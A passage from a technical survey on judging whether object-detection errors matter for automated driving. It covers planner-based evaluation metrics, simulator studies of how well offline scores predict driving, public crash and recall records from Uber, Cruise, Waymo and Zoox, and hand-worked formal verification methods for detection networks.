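S(t) = { z : for some u_E, some u_C and some s in [t, 0], starting from z at time t leads to a collision at time s }.

Here z describes the positions and motion of both vehicles, and u_E and u_C are the controls that the ego vehicle and the other vehicle apply. Time runs from t, which is negative, up to 0. The method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, starts from the collisions and works backwards. It computes a function V(z, t) that is negative for every situation in the zone, by solving

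∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0,

where H is the lowest rate of change of V that the two vehicles' controls can produce. Engineers solve this once and store the result, so looking up an object is quick, though the computation grows steeply with the number of quantities in z.

The zone covers the car that is 25 m ahead at the same speed. If that car brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle doesn't react, they collide after 2.5 s, so any longer time horizon includes it. This is the best answer so far to the complaint about objects that become relevant a second later. However, the zone is large because it accounts for every physically possible action, including the ego vehicle steering into the other car. A follow-up paper, *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, acknowledges that such zones are typically larger than necessary and proposes dividing them by manoeuvre.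 Assuming that the ego vehicle stays in its lane also shrinks them, an approach that *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) attributes to Lyssenko and colleagues.

Topan and colleagues also point out that a relative score can show which of two detectors is better but not whether either is good enough. A zone can instead be used in a pass-or-fail requirement. In their example, the detector must not report a phantom (a nonexistent vehicle) that could make the ego vehicle brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a reaction delay of 0.5 s. At 10 m/s, stopping within that limit takes 19.3 m, including the reaction delay, so reporting a stationary phantom 15 m ahead in the lane would violate the requirement.

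### Comparing plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, avoid setting weights by hand. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a vehicle will go, given a map and the objects around it. For each moment in roughly the next four seconds, this planner assigns a probability to every 0.3 m square of a grid. They run it once on the annotated objects and once on the detector's output, and compare the two sets of probabilities:

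PKL = Σ D( p(x at t + Δ | true objects) ‖ p(x at t + Δ | reported objects) ), where the sum is over the future times Δ.

D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For true probabilities P and distorted ones Q, it is the sum of P·ln(P/Q) over all positions. A perfect detector has a planner KL-divergence (PKL) of 0, and PKL has no upper limit.

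In the invented scene, the grid can be reduced to two outcomes, stopping and driving on. Suppose the planner gives stopping a probability of 95% when it receives both cars, and 2% when the car in the lane is missing. The divergence is then 0.95·ln(0.95/0.02) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.98), or about 3.5. Missing the parked car changes neither probability, so the divergence is 0. The divergence therefore distinguishes the two misses, which the criticality weights failed to do.

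PKL scores on real examples also look sensible. The frame where the detector MEGVII scored worst had a phantom directly ahead of the ego vehicle, which made a truck appear to be reversing towards it. In the frame where it scored best, the ego vehicle was waiting at a light, and several phantom pedestrians made no difference. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports the same pattern in the averages. MEGVII's mAP was 0.49 both when the ego vehicle was stationary and when it was moving at 2 to 4 m/s, but its PKL was 0.13 when stationary and 1.24 when moving.

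The calculation covers only the next few seconds, but a stationary vehicle will move off again. Philion and colleagues also assume that road users don't react to one another during that time and that no new observations arrive. Their planner has no route information, so at an intersection it may give little importance to an oncoming car that the vehicle would hit if it turned left. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* recommends adding route goals for this reason.

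### Change of behaviour and change of cost

PKL measures how much the plan changes, but a large change isn't always dangerous. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, illustrate this with traffic cones. In one case, a phantom cone makes the vehicle take a long detour. In another, a misplaced cone makes it shift slightly to the right and hit the real cone, which is a worse outcome even though the behaviour changes less. An error can also make the vehicle pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right, which changes the path considerably but does no harm.

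They therefore look at how the planner compares its options. Many planners give each possible action a utility, a number that combines safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Let a* be the best action given the true scene p, and a any alternative. The error that turns p into the reported scene q changes the planner's preference for a* over a by

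Δξ(a) = [E_q U(a*) − E_q U(a)] − [E_p U(a*) − E_p U(a)],

where E_q U(a*) is the expected utility of a* if q is correct. Li and Yang's score is the lowest value of Δξ over all the actions that the planner considers. It is 0 if no preference for a* weakens, and negative otherwise.

Suppose a crash in the invented scene has a utility of −100, braking has a utility of −5, and driving on in a clear lane has a utility of 0. With the car in the lane, the planner should prefer braking by 95. Without the car, it prefers driving on by 5, so its preference for braking changes by −100. The table also includes a phantom detection, in which the detector reports a stationary car 20 m ahead in an empty lane. The last column gives the utility the vehicle loses if it acts on the wrong information and never corrects the mistake.

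| Error | Criticality weight | KL divergence | Li and Yang's score | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the car in the lane | 1.00 | 3.5 | −100 | 95 |
| Missing the parked car | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phantom car in an empty lane | 1.00 | 2.8 | −100 | 5 |

Li and Yang's score is the same for a crash and an unnecessary stop because it measures how far the planner's preference moved, not how bad the result is. To measure severity, testers would have to take the action the planner chose from the wrong data and evaluate it in the true scene. Someone would still have to decide how much worse a crash is than a stop, as with a cost matrix for labels.

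The score can also be large when the vehicle's behaviour hardly changes. In one of Li and Yang's tests, the ego vehicle drove almost exactly as before despite phantom vehicles on both sides. Li and Yang's score was −61.7, while PKL, which they write as a negative number, was −0.25. They present this as a serious error that PKL missed. The score may be a useful warning, since a slightly different phantom could have changed the plan, but an error that leaves the plan unchanged isn't a hazard in that situation.

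Li and Yang also compare missing a stationary car at 20, 25 and 30 m. The vehicle drives at 14 m/s and brakes at no more than 4 m/s², so it needs about 30 m to stop. PKL rates the nearest miss worst, as does a metric that weights objects by distance. Li and Yang's score rates the miss at 30 m worst, because that crash was barely avoidable, while the other two would have happened even with perfect detection. However, braking reduces the impact speed even when a crash can't be avoided. With the same stopping distance, a vehicle that detects the car at 20 m hits it at about 9 m/s, and one that never detects it hits it at 14 m/s. Treating the nearer miss as less serious makes sense only if the utility function gives little weight to impact speed.

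These results all depend on the planner. For example, with a braking limit of 6 m/s² the vehicle stops in about 20 m, and a different limit would change which crashes are avoidable. Li and Yang, who work at the self-driving company QCraft, used a planner from its road tests, which averaged 111 miles between interventions. They warn against comparing scores from different planners, so two companies could publish scores for the same detector that can't be compared.

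### Testing the scores against driving

Each planner-based score matched human judgments more often than the score it was compared with. Philion and colleagues collected 730 answers about 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes detection score, a standard benchmark measure, disagreed about which set of errors was more dangerous. People sided with PKL 79% of the time, although the comments suggested that some had not understood the task. Li and Yang asked ten drivers to compare 258 pairs of scenes, and the drivers preferred their score to PKL by 61% to 39%. These studies show that the scores agree with people's intuitions about danger, but not that a car whose detector scores better will crash less.

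Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, concede that there is little evidence so far that knowing an object's relevance makes driving safer. They removed low-criticality detections from the planner's input and measured PKL on ten nuScenes sequences. The mean PKL fell from 79.0 to 43.8 for a lidar detector, but hardly changed for a camera detector, from 4.10 to 4.08. However, they chose the criticality threshold that gave the best PKL on those same sequences. Because a threshold of zero would have removed nothing, the result could not get worse.

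They also tried keeping every report with high criticality, however low its confidence. This recovered a bus that the lidar detector had found but rejected, and the planned path improved. But it also let in many phantoms, and their best mean PKL was 81.4, slightly worse than without the change.

The most direct evidence comes from driving in a simulator. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 detectors. They ran each detector with the same tracker and learned planner, PlanT, on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense simulated traffic. Then they computed offline scores from the logs and checked how well these correlated with the driving results.

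One of the scores was the nuScenes detection score, which is half mAP and half a measure of how accurate the matched boxes are in position, size, heading and speed. The planner-based scores were displacement errors, which measure the distance between the path PlanT planned from the true objects and the path it planned from the detections. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations.

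| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Displacement, averaged over the path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Displacement at the end of the path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The standard metrics did better than the planner-based ones. Plain average precision predicted collisions better than either displacement error, even though PlanT was also driving the car. Schreier and colleagues advise against relying on planner-based metrics alone. On this evidence, a team ranking detectors should start with the nuScenes detection score.

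When Schreier and colleagues weighted AP by the inverse of each object's distance, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, the highest in the study, but its correlation with the driving score fell. They suggest that this weighting favours cautious vehicles, which have fewer collisions but complete less of the route. The result supports giving more weight to nearby objects when the aim is to prevent collisions. The study didn't test the criticality model, Volk and colleagues' score or perception zones, so it doesn't validate them.

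The study also did not include PKL or Li and Yang's score, but displacement error is closely related to PKL. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) shows that if a planner outputs a single path, which is then smoothed with a bell curve to get probabilities, the average squared distance between the paths sets an upper bound on PKL. Displacement error also has the weakness that Li and Yang describe, since a harmless detour adds more to it than a small shift into an obstacle. Li and Yang's score might therefore have done better, but this is a guess.

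The differences between the metrics are also uncertain. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.903 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, and for 0.770 from about 0.44 to 0.92. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the detectors come in pairs of the same type. Half of the detectors were only partly trained, which probably increased the differences in quality and made driving easier to predict than it would be when comparing two good detectors. Li and Yang found that their detector's nuScenes detection score tended to rise throughout 15 rounds of training, while PKL and their own score hardly improved after the seventh. They infer that stopping early might be better for driving, but they base this on the scores alone.

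Offline test results do not always correlate highly with driving performance. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that prediction error on recorded data correlated poorly with how well camera-based driving networks drove in simulation. Offline tests may work better for detectors because the planner and tracker stay the same and only the detections change. But using a single planner also limits what Schreier and colleagues can conclude, since another planner might react to different errors. A stronger test would drive the same detectors with several planners and include PKL, Li and Yang's score, and the criticality weights. That would take a long time, since Schreier and colleagues needed three days on one graphics card to drive the routes with a single detector, compared with about four minutes to compute the offline scores.

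## Crashes and recalls: what kind of error each one was

Crash investigators work backward from a collision to the error behind it. This is harder than predicting how a known error would affect the driving, as testers do, because investigators often don't know what the detector reported. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes in depth. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes the recall reports that manufacturers file. Of the cases below, only Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, has a public second-by-second record of the labels the detector assigned.

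### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Just before 10 pm, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data Uber provided.

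Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, got the goal of driving along that lane. When the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions in its next prediction. Objects labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal either.

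The table follows the NTSB's timeline. The last column applies the braking formula from the discussion of missed objects to the recorded speeds, assuming no reaction time.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop in time (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 |
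| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | 2.7 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | More than 40 |

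Herzberg was walking from left to right across the lanes, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Each time it relabeled her, it discarded the tracking history that could have revealed her sideways movement. Even when a label lasted for a few frames, the prediction was wrong because the software expected a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane to continue along it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose a path around her on the right, the side she was walking towards, and by 1.2 seconds that path no longer avoided her.

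Stopping now required emergency braking, which Uber defined as braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the danger and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that phantom detections could cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. The SUV covered about 19 of the remaining 22 m in that second. By then, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alarm and began slowing the SUV gradually, as Uber had designed it to do. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

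Removing the delay alone would have changed little. Under the 5 m/s³ limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², so the SUV would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h. The four seconds before the delay mattered more, because moderate braking then would have been enough to avoid the collision.

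By the definitions used so far, this was a series of wrong labels, made deadly by the situation and the rest of the software. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, so it wasn't a miss in the everyday sense. A test that ignores labels would count her as found from then on, while a test that requires the right class would count her as missed throughout. Neither result would show how often the label changed, which kept erasing her tracking history. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so this was a functional insufficiency rather than a breakdown.

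It's less certain that the right label would have saved her. In one passage, NTSB investigators write that the software might predict a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's speed, as long as it kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian. In another, they write that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. A steady "pedestrian" label would at least have preserved her tracking history, but whether the SUV would have braked in time depends on which passage is more accurate.

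The car came with an emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off when the system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the brake switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation tested the braking logic but not whether the sensors would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night.

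After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is plausible, but Uber's engineers already knew about this crash when they changed the software, so it's weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

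The NTSB named the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. A database that records only one cause per crash would therefore list the crash under driver distraction, and a researcher searching it for perception errors would miss the best-documented one.

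### Detected but misjudged

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing the person into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard but still hit the person. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged the person along. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. After a collision, the software either keeps the car stopped or makes it pull over, depending on where the impact was and how severe it seems.

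The software mislabeled an event rather than an object. A car whose detector had perfect pedestrian recall could still have the same accident, and the problem wouldn't show up in any of the metrics described so far. Cruise doesn't say whether the car was still tracking the person on the ground, so the detector may also have missed them. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

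A Waymo car made a comparable error about an object in Phoenix on 21 May 2024, when it drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. The crash report that Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces gives the speed as 8 mph (13 km/h), with no injuries. The perception software had not missed the pole. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, the company writes that such a collision could occur if four conditions were all true:

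- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for instance during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, a low score for a pole has the same effect as labelling a concrete block as a plastic bag. The error could have occurred harmlessly many times where one of the other conditions was false, such as on streets where the map showed a kerb in front of the poles. Waymo changed both the software and the map, and either change could prevent a similar crash.

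### Braking with someone close behind

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into hard braking by Cruise cars after three reports of rear-end collisions. In each, the car had braked in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes: the software wrongly predicted the road user's path, the sensors became less precise because the road user was close, or the car responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead.

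Of the three causes, only a false risk ahead resembles the classic phantom, and even there the software may have misjudged a real object. The other two are a prediction error and a measurement error about a real vehicle or cyclist. They also complicate the idea that a car behind rarely matters to a vehicle keeping its lane, because an error about that car's position can matter if the software responds to followers at all.

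Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may be related, but did not say which cause applied to each. It disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall, which covers 1,194 vehicles, to close the inquiry. Cruise also argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. That comparison would help in judging overall risk, but it does not show that the braking in these eight cases was justified.

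Rear-end collisions were also the most common kind in Uber's test fleet. According to the NTSB, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These figures alone don't show how many of those test cars had braked when nothing was in the way.

### Detection or response

Waymo's recall over gates and chains shows how little a manufacturer has to disclose about what went wrong. By the end of 2024, its cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times, without injuries. NHTSA cited seven of these collisions, and Waymo reported another nine. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. That description could fit a missed object, a wrong label, a wrong position or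 a planning fault. A thin chain seems likely to return few lidar points, which would make a miss more likely, but a gate is a large object, so the gate collisions may have had a different cause.

For the recall over flooded roads, the evidence points more clearly to an error in how the car responded to the water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable" water and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that floodwater in San Antonio swept the car away.

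By Waymo's account, this was a planning fault, because the car had the information it needed to stop. The word "potentially" leaves some doubt, since the software may have detected the water but estimated that it was shallow. In that case, the planner would have responded correctly to a wrong measurement. Waymo's first remedy doesn't settle the question, because it narrowed the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system may drive) and left detection and planning unchanged. The new limits are meant to avoid places and times with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA noted in acknowledging it that Waymo still had to supply the final remedy.

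Two months later, an empty car from Zoox, another robotaxi company, drove into the scene of a fire. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers 105 vehicles, heavy smoke obscured the scene and there were no cones around it. The car entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under remote guidance. Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke".

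This looks more like a miss than the flood does, but it's unclear whether the software missed the smoke, the fire scene or both. Smoke has no fixed outline to draw a box around, and it hides whatever is behind it. The software must have detected something eventually, because the car braked hard. Zoox released a software update on 15 July that improves both detection and response, so the fix doesn't show which of them was at fault.

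By then, NHTSA had decided that such events formed a pattern. In an 8 July letter to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called the inability to detect and respond appropriately to such situations a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

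That is the central term of ISO 21448, although the letter doesn't mention the standard, and a developer can't answer it by showing that nothing was broken. But the agency's phrase combines detection and response, and its examples include both. A car that blocks an ambulance may have detected it correctly but had no good rule for getting out of the way. This framing is reasonable for a regulator, who cares about what the whole vehicle does, but an engineer deciding whether to retrain the detector or rewrite the planner needs to know whether detection or response failed.

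### When perception may not be the cause

Waymo's recall over motorway construction zones involves two groups of events. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to a failure to recognise the signs, which would be a miss or a wrong label. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

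The cars drove between cones, so they may have detected each cone as an obstacle without recognising that the row closed the lane. If so, an object detector could score perfectly in a scene where the car does something dangerous. This is a guess, and Waymo's wording would also fit a car that recognised the closure and entered anyway to avoid something it rated as worse.

Waymo updated the software on all the affected cars by the end of June, but the problem seems to have continued. According to press reports collected by The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after three more cars entered construction zones. Waymo then filed another recall over closed lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy, and one over intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

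The school-bus recall is the clearest case of a company ruling out a detection error as the cause. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for the bus and then drove on too early. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do, and some of them then calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove past it.

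Under the definition used here, this is not a misclassification hazard, because the error arose after perception. The object list could have contained the right bus in the right place with its stop arm out. An earlier Cruise recall seems to belong in the same category. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* says the company's software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, which can happen without a detection error.

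Later events cast some doubt on Waymo's explanation. The Machine Record reports, again from press coverage, that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. If that is right, either the fix was incomplete or some cars were passing buses for another reason, perhaps because they failed to recognise the lights or the stop arm.

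### The limits of incident records

An error usually enters the public record only after something visible has happened. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The software may well have switched labels on other people during those trips, but if the cars drove on safely, nobody outside Uber would have heard about it. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency's school-bus inquiry into Waymo began with a media report of a single incident. NHTSA judged it highly likely at the time that similar incidents had already occurred, given how far Waymo's cars drive. In its 2023 inquiry into Cruise cars and pedestrians, NHTSA relied on two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

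Companies may have much better evidence. Senator Markey's office (2026) cites former Tesla workers who labeled videos from its cars and described repeated cases in which a car failed to avoid a construction zone or nearly hit children. This is a second-hand account from critics of the company. Still, a researcher would need recordings of near misses to estimate how many errors are dangerous, because crash reports leave out the far larger number of errors that caused no harm.

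Companies also disclose little about causes. In the five Waymo recall reports discussed here, and in Zoox's, the cause field is blank or marked "not reported", although the defect description sometimes gives part of the cause. Summaries can also omit details. In its summary of the pole recall, NHTSA says only that the system could fail to avoid a pole or similar object, and leaves out the damage score that explains why.

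Some of the answers companies give regulators are not public. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025) reports that NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software since October 2024 over four collisions in poor visibility, one of them fatal. When the agency also asked about Tesla's robotaxis, Tesla asked to keep its answers confidential. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that no public version of a later response was available.

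A fairly detailed crash description may not show which type of error occurred. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, Waymo reported minor injuries. The detector may have found the child late, or it may have reported the child in the first frame in which any sensor could detect them. In the second case, the question is whether the planner should have made the car drive more slowly past parked cars at drop-off time.

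Incident counts can mislead if the amount of driving changes, because they are not rates. The seven gate and chain collisions NHTSA listed happened over almost 17 months, and the additional nine Waymo listed happened over about nine months. The number per month more than doubled, but the fleet was growing, and the two lists overlap in time and come from different sources. The number of vehicles in a recall doesn't show the collision rate either. Waymo lists 100% of the affected vehicles as defective because they run the same software, whether or not a particular car ever hit a gate.

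Dividing by mileage is better, but it can still be the wrong measure. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gives for that period, this is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. But a citation requires a witness or a camera, and *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, alone had documented. Most of the miles driven also involved no school bus. To find out how often the cars fail, testers would need to know how many times the cars met a bus with its stop arm out, which Waymo's recall report doesn't include.

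## Proving properties of the detection network

A mathematical proof can cover images that nobody has recorded, whereas crash records and test drives cover only those that a vehicle's cameras recorded. Engineers first define a set of images, for example every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. A program called a verifier then uses the network's weights to calculate limits on what the detector could output for any image in the set. If every output within those limits is acceptable, no image in the set can cause the error being checked for.

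### What a proof covers

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness:

for every image x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε in every pixel, the output f(x) is correct.

Here x₀ is a recorded image, f is the network, and ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel. Pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in steps of 1/255, called grey levels. If ε is two grey levels, each pixel value can take five levels. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 pixel values, so the set contains about 10⁸⁵⁸⁹ images, far too many to test one by one.

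A verifier is sound if it only confirms properties that are true, and complete if it can prove or disprove every property given enough time. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Such a failure is evidence of a fault only if the verifier also finds a counterexample, an image in the set that produces the error.

The proof applies only to the chosen photographs and changes. It can't show that the detector will recognise the next pedestrian the car meets, because her image isn't among those covered. It also requires the correct label for x₀, which usually comes from a human annotator.

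### Interval bounds worked by hand

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose an invented detector looks at two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), score = h₂ − h₁.

The max(0, ·) step is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common building block of image networks. For the original image, h₁ is 0.1, h₂ is 0.9 and the score is 0.8. The detector reports an object if the score is at least 0.5. To find out whether the object could vanish when each pixel changes by up to 0.1, IBP goes through the network layer by layer:

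1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The ReLU turns negative values into 0, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.3.
3. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and so does h₂.
4. The score is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and at most 1.1 − 0 = 1.1.

Since 0.4 is below the cut-off, IBP can't prove that the object won't vanish. The true lowest score is 0.6, so the object can't in fact vanish. IBP gets a lower value because it combines the lowest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.6. If the pixels may change by only 0.05, the same steps give a lowest score of 0.6 and the proof succeeds.

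A verifier can get a tighter bound by keeping track of how each value depends on the pixels. Between −0.1 and 0.3, the straight line 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075 is never below h₁. Substituting it for h₁ gives

score ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.075 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.075,

which is at least 0.55, so the object stays. The CROWN family of verifiers works this way. Another option is to divide the range of x₁ into four equal parts and run IBP on each, which also gives 0.55. Complete verifiers keep dividing the problem until they have an answer, but the number of parts can grow exponentially.

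IBP takes little compute, since it needs only two passes through the network to find the bounds, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022). *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks it as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods. α-CROWN, which also adjusts the slopes of the straight lines it uses as bounds, is the slowest and tightest.

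### Why detectors are harder to verify than classifiers

For a classifier, the verifier only has to show that the right class keeps the highest score. A detector outputs many candidate boxes, and as the image changes, a different box may become the best match for the same car.

IoU, the overlap score usually used to test for a match, is harder to verify. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) points out that IoU depends on several coordinates at once and isn't piecewise linear, while formal methods concentrate on linear properties.

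Detectors also delete duplicate boxes, a step called non-maximum suppression. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for YOLO, a widely used family of image detectors. With the paper's settings, it drops every box with a confidence below 0.25 and any box whose IoU with a more confident box of the same class is 0.45 or more. The step can therefore drop a box that fits a pedestrian well and keep a more confident one that fits her badly.

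The size of the network also makes proofs difficult. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO network with 640-by-640-pixel images.

### Proofs about a single box

Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wanted to prove that a detector keeps finding a runway. They used an existing verifier to calculate the range of possible positions for each edge of the reported box, then worked out the lowest IoU that these ranges allow.

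A car 4 m long and 2 m wide illustrates the second step. Suppose the reported front and rear edges can each be off by up to 0.5 m, while the sides are exact. The reported box then has an area of 6 to 10 m² and shares 6 to 8 m² with the true one. Plain interval arithmetic gives a minimum IoU of 6 / (8 + 10 − 6) = 0.5, which is too low because it combines the smallest shared area with the largest box. The largest box is 5 m long and covers the whole car, so it shares 8 m² with the true box, not 6 m². Cohen and colleagues show that IoU rises whenever an edge moves towards its true position, wherever the other edges are. The lowest value must therefore occur with every edge at one end of its range. Checking those combinations gives a minimum of 6/8 = 0.75, which is above KITTI's threshold of 0.7.

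They tested the method on 40 images of handwritten digits and 40 synthetic images of a runway, and required an IoU of at least 0.5. With noise of up to 0.0006 per pixel, they proved 75% of the runway cases using the exact overlap bound and 2.8% using plain interval arithmetic. Both results used CROWN for the first step; with IBP for that step, they proved no cases. When the noise limit rose to 0.0008, the share proved with the exact bound fell to 27.8%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0006 is about a seventh of a grey level, which is too small for an 8-bit image to represent.

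Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, build the overlap test into the network, so that existing verifiers can handle it. (An earlier version is Raviv, Elboher and colleagues' *Formal Verification of Object Detection* (2024).) Most verifiers don't support division, so they replace "IoU is greater than τ" with an equivalent condition:

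shared area − τ × combined area > 0.

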